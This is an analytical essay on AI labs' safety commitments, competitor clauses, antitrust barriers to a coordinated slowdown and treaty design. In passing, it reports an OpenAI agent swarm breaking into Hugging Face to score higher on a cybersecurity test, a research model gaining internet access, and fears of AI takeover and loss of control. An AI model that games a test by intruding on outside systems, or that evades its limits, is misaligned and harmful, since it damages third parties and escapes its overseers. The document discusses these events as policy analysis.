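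These reasons do not all support the same change. A promise to provide security that no company can provide is worth little, so it was reasonable to revise it. But a lab can stop training without help from an intelligence agency, so the security problem does not justify dropping the promise to stop. Uncertain test results did not require dropping it either, because Anthropic had previously responded to such uncertainty by applying the stricter safeguards. The main reason for dropping it is the argument about competition, which depends on how much good Anthropic does by staying near the front.

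Critics thought the damage went beyond Anthropic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund wrote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints, but they worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

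Anthropic could always revise the policy, so the old promise was probably never as firm as many people believed. Anthropic has published nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Its board must approve each change in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so its rivals and the public may get no advance notice. By contrast, Japan had to give two years' notice to leave the Washington naval treaty.

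Anthropic's remaining promise to delay depends on where the other labs are. The middle column lists Anthropic's duty for its most advanced models, and the last column lists what would end that duty.

| Position of rivals | What Anthropic promises | What would end the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Losing its significant lead |
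| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good | One such rival becoming careless |
| At least one close rival is careless, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing | |

The promise to delay that applies to a lab in the lead needs no one else's cooperation, but it lasts only as long as the lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead, rivals could end its duty to delay in about six months by catching up. To judge its lead, Anthropic would also need to know what rivals were developing in secret.

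The promise to match careful rivals is much easier to undo, because any one rival near the frontier can release Anthropic from it by being careless or secretive. If four rivals have such models, and each independently has an 80% chance of convincing Anthropic that its safeguards are strong, the chance that all four succeed is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought that appropriate. It must also be open about using a rival as a reason to go ahead. If the risk from the industry's models is high and Anthropic relies partly on that reason, its next risk report must compare its safeguards with those of competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

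Anthropic still sets itself goals that do not depend on rivals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early. Anthropic set and graded this goal itself, and meeting it did not require giving up a lead over rivals, so this success is weak evidence about what the company would do if safety required a long delay.

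### Who decides when the promises apply

Anthropic's promises to delay cover only models that cross a threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. If a normal year's progress were equivalent to using 9 times as much compute, a year at the doubled pace would be equivalent to using 81 times as much (9²).

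On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The evaluation group METR had reviewed an earlier set of models in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

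So the duty to delay could begin with one of the next models. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had, because Anthropic judges both its own models and its rivals', largely from private information. Whatever rivals do, if a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold and Anthropic removes important information from the public version, an outside reviewer must see the fuller version and publish an assessment.

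### When matching a careless rival adds risk

If a lab publishes the weights of a model that has no safeguards and can help design a biological weapon, a determined attacker will use that model. A rival lab may have an equally capable model that refuses such requests, but the refusals cost money to maintain and sometimes block honest biologists. The rival may then see little reason to keep paying for the refusals.

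The argument is fairly good for this kind of attacker, because the first unsafe model makes the attack possible and a second adds little. The argument is even stronger for protection against theft, since nobody needs to steal a model if they can download an equally capable one. The EU's code of practice seems to accept this comparison for theft, according to Williams and colleagues, but it is less clear whether it does for other safeguards.

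Accidents are different because they usually rise with the number of users. Suppose a firm's chatbot has 100 million users and causes one serious incident, such as dangerous medical advice, per million users. If the firm weakens its safeguards and the rate rises to three per million, its incidents rise from 100 to 300, whatever its rivals do. If a careless rival with 50 million users already had three incidents per million, the total for both firms would rise by 80%, from 250 to 450, even though the firm would be no worse per user than its rival.

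The risk of losing control of AI may also add up across companies. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss of control. A second model with the same independent risk would almost double the chance of at least one such event, to 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The chance could be higher if the models helped each other.

Even for deliberate misuse, a lab can add risk by dropping its safeguards when a rival's model is already unsafe. It adds none only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it, and would get no extra help from using both. Suppose 20 people want help with an attack, but only 15 know that the rival's model will provide it. If a more famous lab then drops its safeguards, the other five can get help too, an increase of a third. Attackers might also combine the models if each is good at a different part of the task.

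The lab also has to judge whether the rival's model is equally capable, whether its safeguards are really weaker, and whether matching those weaker safeguards would be harmless. If it has an 80% chance of being right about each, independently, it has about a 51% chance of being right about all three. Companies keep many safeguards confidential, and a lab that would save money by finding its rival careless is biased toward that conclusion.

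Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If ten decisions in a row each raise the total risk by 5%, each company might reasonably call its own contribution minor, but the total rises by 63%. OpenAI has promised to stay more careful than the rival, which limits how far it can lower its safeguards in one step. But if every other lab followed the same rule, the least careful lab would still set the level for all of them, as in the weakest-link game, because the others would only have to be slightly more careful than it is.

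Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline lower its standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. They note that similar reasoning sometimes appears in research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already study the same virus, but that research is heavily regulated.

Courts may give labs a reason to keep their safeguards. A company that removed a safeguard against a danger it had recognised would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. In some countries it could also be liable even if a rival's model would have caused the same harm.

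Competitor clauses make most sense when they cover one specific safeguard. For example, a clause might let a lab relax its protections against model theft when an equally capable model is already public. A clause that lets a lab relax all its safeguards after one rival's failure is much harder to justify, because some of those safeguards would still prevent harm.

### How outside reviewers graded the change

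For the summer 2026 *AI Safety Index*, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents, research and test results available up to 3 June, and survey answers from five of the companies. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators and graded each area from A to F against an absolute standard. The published scores are averages, and the individual grades are confidential.

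| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F | D |

Reviewers gave Anthropic the highest grade for its safety framework a few months after it dropped its promise to stop, but they criticised the change and recommended that Anthropic reverse it. They described the weakened pledges at the four largest labs as moving the goalposts, and noted that some companies had made their promises conditional on what competitors did.

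The grades depend heavily on the panel's judgement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights. These are good reasons to give little weight to the difference between a C and a C+. They matter less for the finding about weakened pledges, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a policy.

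### The dispute with the Defense Department

A lab may also refuse work it considers dangerous, whatever its competitors do. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute.

How much such a refusal achieves depends on the terms the department can get from other firms. The institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which once banned military uses, now seek defence partnerships, as xAI and Mistral already did. If one of them accepted the work without limits, the department could do everything Anthropic had refused to allow. If the replacement insisted on the same limits, the refusal would have worked, though Anthropic would still have lost the money.

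Even if a rival offers an unrestricted model, it might take time to install and be less capable. Suppose a customer with a two-year contract needs four months to switch, then gets 90% as much use from the new model. It would lose four months of use during the switch and the equivalent of two more over the remaining 20 months, in total a quarter of the contract's value. That loss could matter in a crisis, but it would shrink as the rival's model improved.

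The refusal is also evidence about Anthropic's priorities, because the company gave up money to keep its limits. But other labs may have learned from it that refusing is expensive. If every capable lab had insisted on the same limits, the department would have had to accept them, do without the most capable models, or use the law to force a supplier to cooperate.

A lab that keeps its limits may still be unable to check whether a customer respects them. An interviewer asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. Other labs would have the same problem unless their contracts let them see enough of how the military used their models.

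## The 2026 attempt by leading labs to slow down together

In 2026 the largest labs began to discuss a slowdown that would cover all of them. More than 1,200 employees of leading labs had already signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Fortune (2026) reported in July. The statement asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

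The labs had also been alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced his company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

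Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that labs keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI goes wrong. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two would be useful.

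| Step | Who has to act | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each lab, alone | Anthropic had begun working with them, and OpenAI had promised to do the same. |
| Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | The frontier labs in democratic countries, with some government support | The labs had announced no common limit. |
| Agreement with authoritarian governments | The United States, its allies and China | Washington had set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. |

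Amodei divides an agreement with China into levels of difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent.

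China also limits how much the democratic labs can slow down without it. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would pull ahead if these labs slowed by more than their lead. In November he put that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. If Chinese labs kept their pace, a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of it, and four such delays would use up nearly all of a six-month lead.

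### What the other labs promised

The chief executives responded within hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 that afternoon. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said the details needed working through.

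Altman promised the most. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators and share more soon. He had also just told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. Musk and Hassabis did not commit their companies to anything specific.

By the end of the day, four labs had endorsed a slower pace and two had promised to let evaluators in, but no lab had promised to slow down by a specific amount. Berkowitz's description of the moguls as having "vowed to limit themselves" therefore seems too generous.

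David Sacks, a former Trump official with a large following in Silicon Valley, spent the day publicising the argument that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up. He then dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or rules that suit the companies they regulate. President Trump also resisted the idea, and ABC News listed his opposition among the main obstacles, along with the profit motive and foreign competition.

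In his dare, Sacks ignored the main reason for acting together, which is that a lab slowing down alone may only lose its place. But the kind of restraint he described carries the least legal risk.

### Why separate promises are safer in law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so a court has to decide whether there was an agreement. If Anthropic delays a model for six weeks because its managers think that is wise, and Google later delays a model for its own reasons, they have made no agreement. But if the two companies promise each other to delay, they may have broken the law, even if customers wait no longer than they would have otherwise.

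Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering the justification. An agreement to restrict output is a standard example. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause has the same form, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

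A good motive might not help even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's defence that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who are not party to any sale. But a lab would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

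The possible cost is large because a company that loses in court pays three times the damage it caused. If 10 million subscribers proved that a pact had cost them $20 each, the labs would owe $600 million instead of $200 million. State attorneys general could also sue, even if the federal government had decided not to.

The legal risk depends on how the labs design the pause. Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other labs then stop work on similar models. The risk is low if each lab decides for itself, under public pressure, and highest if the labs formally agree to pause. It falls in between if each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. That is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one lab's failed test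 would still reduce another lab's output.

The features that would make a pause last are therefore the ones that would help a plaintiff prove a conspiracy.

| Feature of a pact | Why it helps the pact last | Why it adds legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Written commitments | Each lab knows what the others have promised. | They are direct evidence of an agreement and its terms. |
| Notice when a model fails a test | The others can stop before they build the same thing. | One lab's result holds back a competitor's product. |
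| Joint inspection | Members discover cheating sooner. | It suggests that competitors are policing each other's output. |
| Penalties for leaving | Leaving becomes less profitable. | Price cartels punish their members in the same way. |

The loss of joint inspection could be enough to make a pact fail. In an earlier example, a pact failed once its members needed four months to detect cheating. Labs that cannot inspect one another might learn of a secret training run only when a rival releases the model, which could easily take that long. To avoid this, each lab's evaluators could report to the public instead of to the other labs. Rivals would then learn most of what they needed without agreeing to anything, though a court might still ask why they had all adopted the same arrangement.

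### The consumers' lawsuit

Six days after the essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They argue that such a slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

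*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements, without leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies must have known they were coordinating because they asked for a waiver, and that going ahead without one proves intent.

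Under that reasoning, a company would be punished for checking whether its plan was legal. It would also be dangerous for a lab to say publicly, as Anthropic already had in June, that it would slow down if others did.

The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone is not enough for a case like this to survive dismissal. "Dario is right" is probably not a promise to do anything. Lehane's statement is more of a problem for the companies because it confirms contact between competitors, though they could lawfully have worked together on many safety questions. The companies' best evidence may be how little they slowed down that autumn, since an agreement to restrict output should have had a visible effect.

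Unlike GARM, the advertisers' alliance, these four companies can afford a long court case. The suit could still make them more careful about what they say to one another, and a judge's order would apply to all four.

### The request for a waiver

Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver that, as Constantin explains, would only require governments to allow competitors to hold certain safety conversations. Even with the waiver, American labs could face a competition case in the European Union, where they also sell. The EU stopped granting individual exemptions from its competition law in 2004, and its only informal protection for standards that competitors write together covers sustainability.

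The idea of a waiver predated the essay. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The administration was much less receptive. On 15 September, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He argued that the regulations would keep out new competitors and the exemption would let existing ones cooperate. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

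The administration later described the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 reports that the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than permission to talk. The exemption and the permission to talk may be separate requests, but the difference matters because a waiver for conversations would not protect an agreement about output.

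Critics outside government were just as hostile. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and think safety talks can go ahead under a better structure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a group of antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber published the answers without names and didn't say how many people held each view, so they are a rough guide to expert opinion.

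Several of the experts preferred a *business review letter*. A company describes a plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently expects to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission can give similar advisory opinions. A letter could cover one arrangement, such as a shared auditor, and the department could decline to approve anything that looked like a cartel. But a letter would not stop consumers or state governments from suing, and one expert doubted that today's agencies would handle these reviews well.

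Another suggestion was a standard-setting body, which could work on common safety tests under existing law. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that the labs already have more room for joint safety work than people in the debate assume (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). If he is right, a lab that cites antitrust law to explain its inaction may have other reasons. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint testing, information sharing and pooling of resources. These are all easier to defend than a pause because none of them requires a lab to sell less.

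A law requiring every lab to stop at certain thresholds would remove most of the antitrust problem, because labs that obeyed it would not be conspiring. In June, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law.

### What the labs did that autumn

| Lab | What its leader said in September | What it had done by early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It would admit embedded evaluators and agreed on the need for pacing. | It paused training for 11 days, shelved one model and released another. |
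| Google DeepMind | Amodei's direction was correct. | It released four models in seven weeks. |
| Anthropic | It would admit evaluators at once and wanted joint limits later. | It began work with evaluators, released a new model and then delayed the training of the next generation. |

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause was not a response to Amodei's essay, though the timing suggests one. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI made these useful changes alone, and it ended the pause once it had dealt with the problem.

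In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it did poorly on alignment tests. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

Google DeepMind shows little sign of having slowed down, though Hassabis had not promised that it would. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, as the lab's fourth model in seven weeks. Releases are a crude measure of pace, since a lab can build several models from the same research. But on 29 November the lab attributed part of Gemini's recent progress to AI helping to improve itself, a day before Amodei asked Congress to limit that practice, as Constantin noted.

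METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on a capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI. Three weeks later Amodei announced that the company's next generation of models would start pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in January, at least six weeks late.

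Amodei wants to use the time to protect the new model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. He said no incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if the work was not good enough by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and Constantin reports that more than 100 others were joining them, including several senior leaders from the teams that make its models more capable.

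Six weeks is a significant delay among labs that Amodei describes as rarely more than a few months apart, but it is much less significant relative to METR's estimate. If Anthropic now advances twice as fast as before and stopped all research for six weeks of a year, it would still advance 2 × 46/52, or about 1.8 times as fast as before. Anthropic is delaying only the start of one training run, not stopping all research.

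Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumours were circulating that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption. But the rise makes it harder for a lab to claim that its shareholders would never tolerate a short delay.

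### The 14-day wait

Amodei's second essay also proposes requiring a lab that trains a significantly more powerful model to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. This would give people time to find out whether the model was trustworthy before it influenced its successor. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own.

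A rough calculation shows why Anthropic might choose the short version when acting alone. Suppose a new model lets researchers work twice as fast. A lab that waits 14 days to use it loses seven days of progress, and one that waits 60 to 90 days loses 30 to 45. If the lab trained three such models a year, it would lose about three weeks with the short wait and three to four and a half months with the long one. The longer delay is as large as the usual gap between American labs.

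The actual losses are probably smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. But 14 days may be too short to find a problem that a model hides well. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

### Embedded evaluators in practice

Anthropic's evaluators get desks, badges and company laptops, and they are allowed to publish what they find. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds a broken promise at Anthropic can tell the public, but can't fine the company or stop a training run.

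This objection is fair, but publicity alone has some effect. METR's November assessment used internal data and interviews with staff. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic had understated in its August risk report how much AI was speeding up its research. Outsiders would have struggled to discover that. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

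Anthropic may well be right about that. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its speed could also encourage rivals to take more risks, as in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. Evaluators would therefore be sensible to publish compliance findings first, such as whether Anthropic had kept its 14-day wait.

The arrangement also depends on the evaluators. Few organisations have METR's expertise, and if several labs relied on the same one, a lawsuit or a loss of funding could leave them all without an evaluator. GARM's members also relied on a single organisation that was vulnerable in this way.

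### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

The Accord relies on several kinds of checks. On 3 December, Reuters reported that each company had agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A White House task force set both deadlines.

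The commitments are voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline would break no law. It might annoy an administration that decides on export licences and government contracts, which could matter more to Nvidia or SpaceX than a fine. But this threat would weaken if the administration lost interest in the subject.

The Accord's commitments on safety teams and auditors raise little antitrust concern, because they don't require any company to sell less or release anything later. This is also the Accord's main limit, since a company could meet both deadlines and still train its next model as fast as it liked. If the companies used the Accord to agree on a slower pace, the president's signature might not protect them from antitrust law. In a 1940 case about oil prices, the Supreme Court said that tacit approval from government officials would not have made the oil companies' scheme legal.

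### Whose interest does a slowdown serve?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Amodei was proposing a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf says Amodei was worried enough to write his essay but not enough to delay the share sale. He concludes that nobody should rely on the AI industry to restrain itself.

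Whoever is ahead has an obvious reason to favor a limit on everyone's speed, as the dispute over naval limits showed. A rule that also required expensive audits could keep out smaller companies, as Ferguson suggested.

Not all of Amodei's proposals fit this explanation. He also wants to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and the leading lab would reach those thresholds first. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that complying with a federal law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits and that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. Anthropic also delayed its own model without getting a waiver, a law or a promise from anyone else, which is roughly what Sacks had dared it to do.

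Other critics think Anthropic has done too little. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and called for a ban on self-improving AI. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, some because they thought it had pushed the whole industry closer to self-improving AI.

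Amodei replies that a careful company in the lead can raise its rivals' standards, for example by attracting recruits who care about safety, which makes rivals compete for them. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks the benefit isn't worth the acceleration, because he considers Anthropic's standards far too low and because, as Amodei concedes, a lab can set an example from second place. Events that autumn partly supported both views. OpenAI matched the promise on evaluators within hours, but Google kept releasing models, and until the end of November Anthropic gave up very little by setting its example.

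People who distrust Amodei's motives have good reason to want outsiders to check what Anthropic does, but weaker reason to reject a limit that would also bind Anthropic, since a rule can be useful even if the person proposing it would profit.

### If one lab left

| Commitment | Are the others still bound? | Do they still gain by complying? | Does it still reduce the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, since each lab promises separately | Probably, because access costs little | Yes, at the labs that keep them |
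| Anthropic's delay | Yes, since it has no condition about rivals | Less with each week that rivals advance | A little, for Anthropic's own model |
| The 14-day wait | Yes, though it is only an experiment | Probably, because it costs about a week per model | Very little |
| The Accord | Their pledges remain, but nobody can enforce them in court | Probably, while the White House cares | Yes, at the other companies |
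| The proposed joint limit | It depends on terms nobody has written | Probably not, if a leading lab leaves | Not much |

The evaluators, the delay and the 14-day wait hold up fairly well when another firm leaves because each depends on only one company. Google's releases did not free Anthropic from any of them. The main risk is that Anthropic itself abandons them. Amodei could shorten the delay or end the wait at any time without breaking a contract, although people would notice. If Anthropic fell behind, or its new shareholders became less patient, his promise to extend the delay beyond January would become harder to keep.

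The Accord probably depends more on the White House than on any other member. If Meta dropped out, the other five companies could keep their safety teams and auditors, but if the administration lost interest, all six would simultaneously lose a shared reason to comply.

The joint limit would reduce the risk the most, but it is also the most fragile. Suppose the leading American labs were level and agreed to advance at half speed. If one left and returned to full speed, after six months it would be three months ahead, which is about as large a lead as any American lab has had recently. The others would have to choose between staying in while that lead grew and leaving too. They would also still face the lawsuits over the agreement, even though it no longer slowed the most advanced lab.

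Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are therefore each pivotal to a joint limit, and SpaceX, Meta or a Chinese lab that had never joined could become pivotal by catching up. By early December, only Anthropic had given up any time for the sake of pacing, and it had given up six weeks.

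## Designing a commitment to survive a departure

Nobody has yet written the terms of a joint limit on the pace of AI, so its drafters could still make it more likely to survive a member's departure. Governments have tried many of the possible terms in other treaties, though rarely when a rival could gain a decisive lead within months.

### Promises that keep their value

A drafter first has to decide what the members will promise. Suppose each of five labs has a 2% chance each year of losing a dangerous model to thieves, and better security would halve that. Without better security, the chance of at least one theft in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If all five labs improve their security, the chance falls to 4.9%. If one lab drops out, it is 5.9%, so the other four still provide about 80% of the benefit.

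A shared delay is much more fragile. If one of five evenly matched labs ignores a six-month delay, the first model of the next generation arrives as early as it would have without the delay. Security promises would also lose much of their value, though rarely all of it, if thieves always attacked the lab with the weakest defences.

Amodei wants federal law to cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without people), and the overall pace of AI. Risk assessments, audits and evaluators would still do some good if one company ignored them, while limits on speed or pace would lose most of their value. It makes sense to put the two kinds of commitment in separate agreements, so that the audits continue if the limits on speed or pace collapse.

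However, durable promises tend to require less of a lab, and a lab may offer them instead of agreeing to a delay. Each member also has less reason to stay if the others will keep their commitments after it leaves, as in the earlier example of ten labs.

### Thresholds that give nobody a veto

The drafter then has to decide how much participation the pact needs before it takes effect. Suppose five labs have 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the compute that the pact is meant to cover. If labs with 80% of the compute must join, either of the two largest can block the pact by staying out. No single lab has a veto if the threshold is at most 100% minus the largest lab's share, or 70% in this example.

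The same threshold can decide when the pact ends, so that one member's exit doesn't release the others. But the pact could then bind four labs while the largest one races. A low threshold also removes only the vetoes that the rules create, not the veto ASML has because no other firm can replace it.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, nearly gave the United States a veto. To take effect, the treaty needed 11 ratifications from members responsible for at least two-thirds of world consumption of these chemicals, and American industry used about a third. Without the United States, nearly every other large consumer would have had to ratify.

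The Montreal Protocol's rules for later changes were better. When members agree to tighten limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, the change binds all of them six months later. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the original treaty but only 72 had ratified the amendment agreed in Copenhagen in 1992, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). An AI pact will probably need frequent changes as the technology improves, so requiring every member to ratify each one would give members many chances to drop out.

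### How the Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive

The treaty mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Before scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments had agreed only to cooperate on research.

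Phasing out CFCs looked expensive because more than $128 billion of American equipment relied on them, and manufacturers argued that no economically viable alternative existed. In October 1986, the chemical company DuPont announced that substitutes could be on sale in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Eleven months later, governments agreed in Montreal that developed countries would halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998.

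A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol would still benefit from the ozone layer, and could attract manufacturers that wanted to keep using CFCs. The treaty therefore restricted trade with non-members. Members banned imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members in 1990 and exports to them in 1993. They also agreed to stop importing non-members' products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

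Members considered going further and banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards. In 1993 an expert panel concluded that detecting the traces would cost too much, and the members dropped the idea. By then, the threat of a ban had probably helped persuade South Korea to join.

South Korea joined the treaty in 1992, though it had a good reason to stay out. Its production rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European customers.

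India and China said they would join only if richer countries provided enough help with the cost of switching. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund with $160 million for its first three years, plus $80 million to cover India and China. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply. Very few of them had joined before the deal on the fund, but membership grew quickly afterwards.

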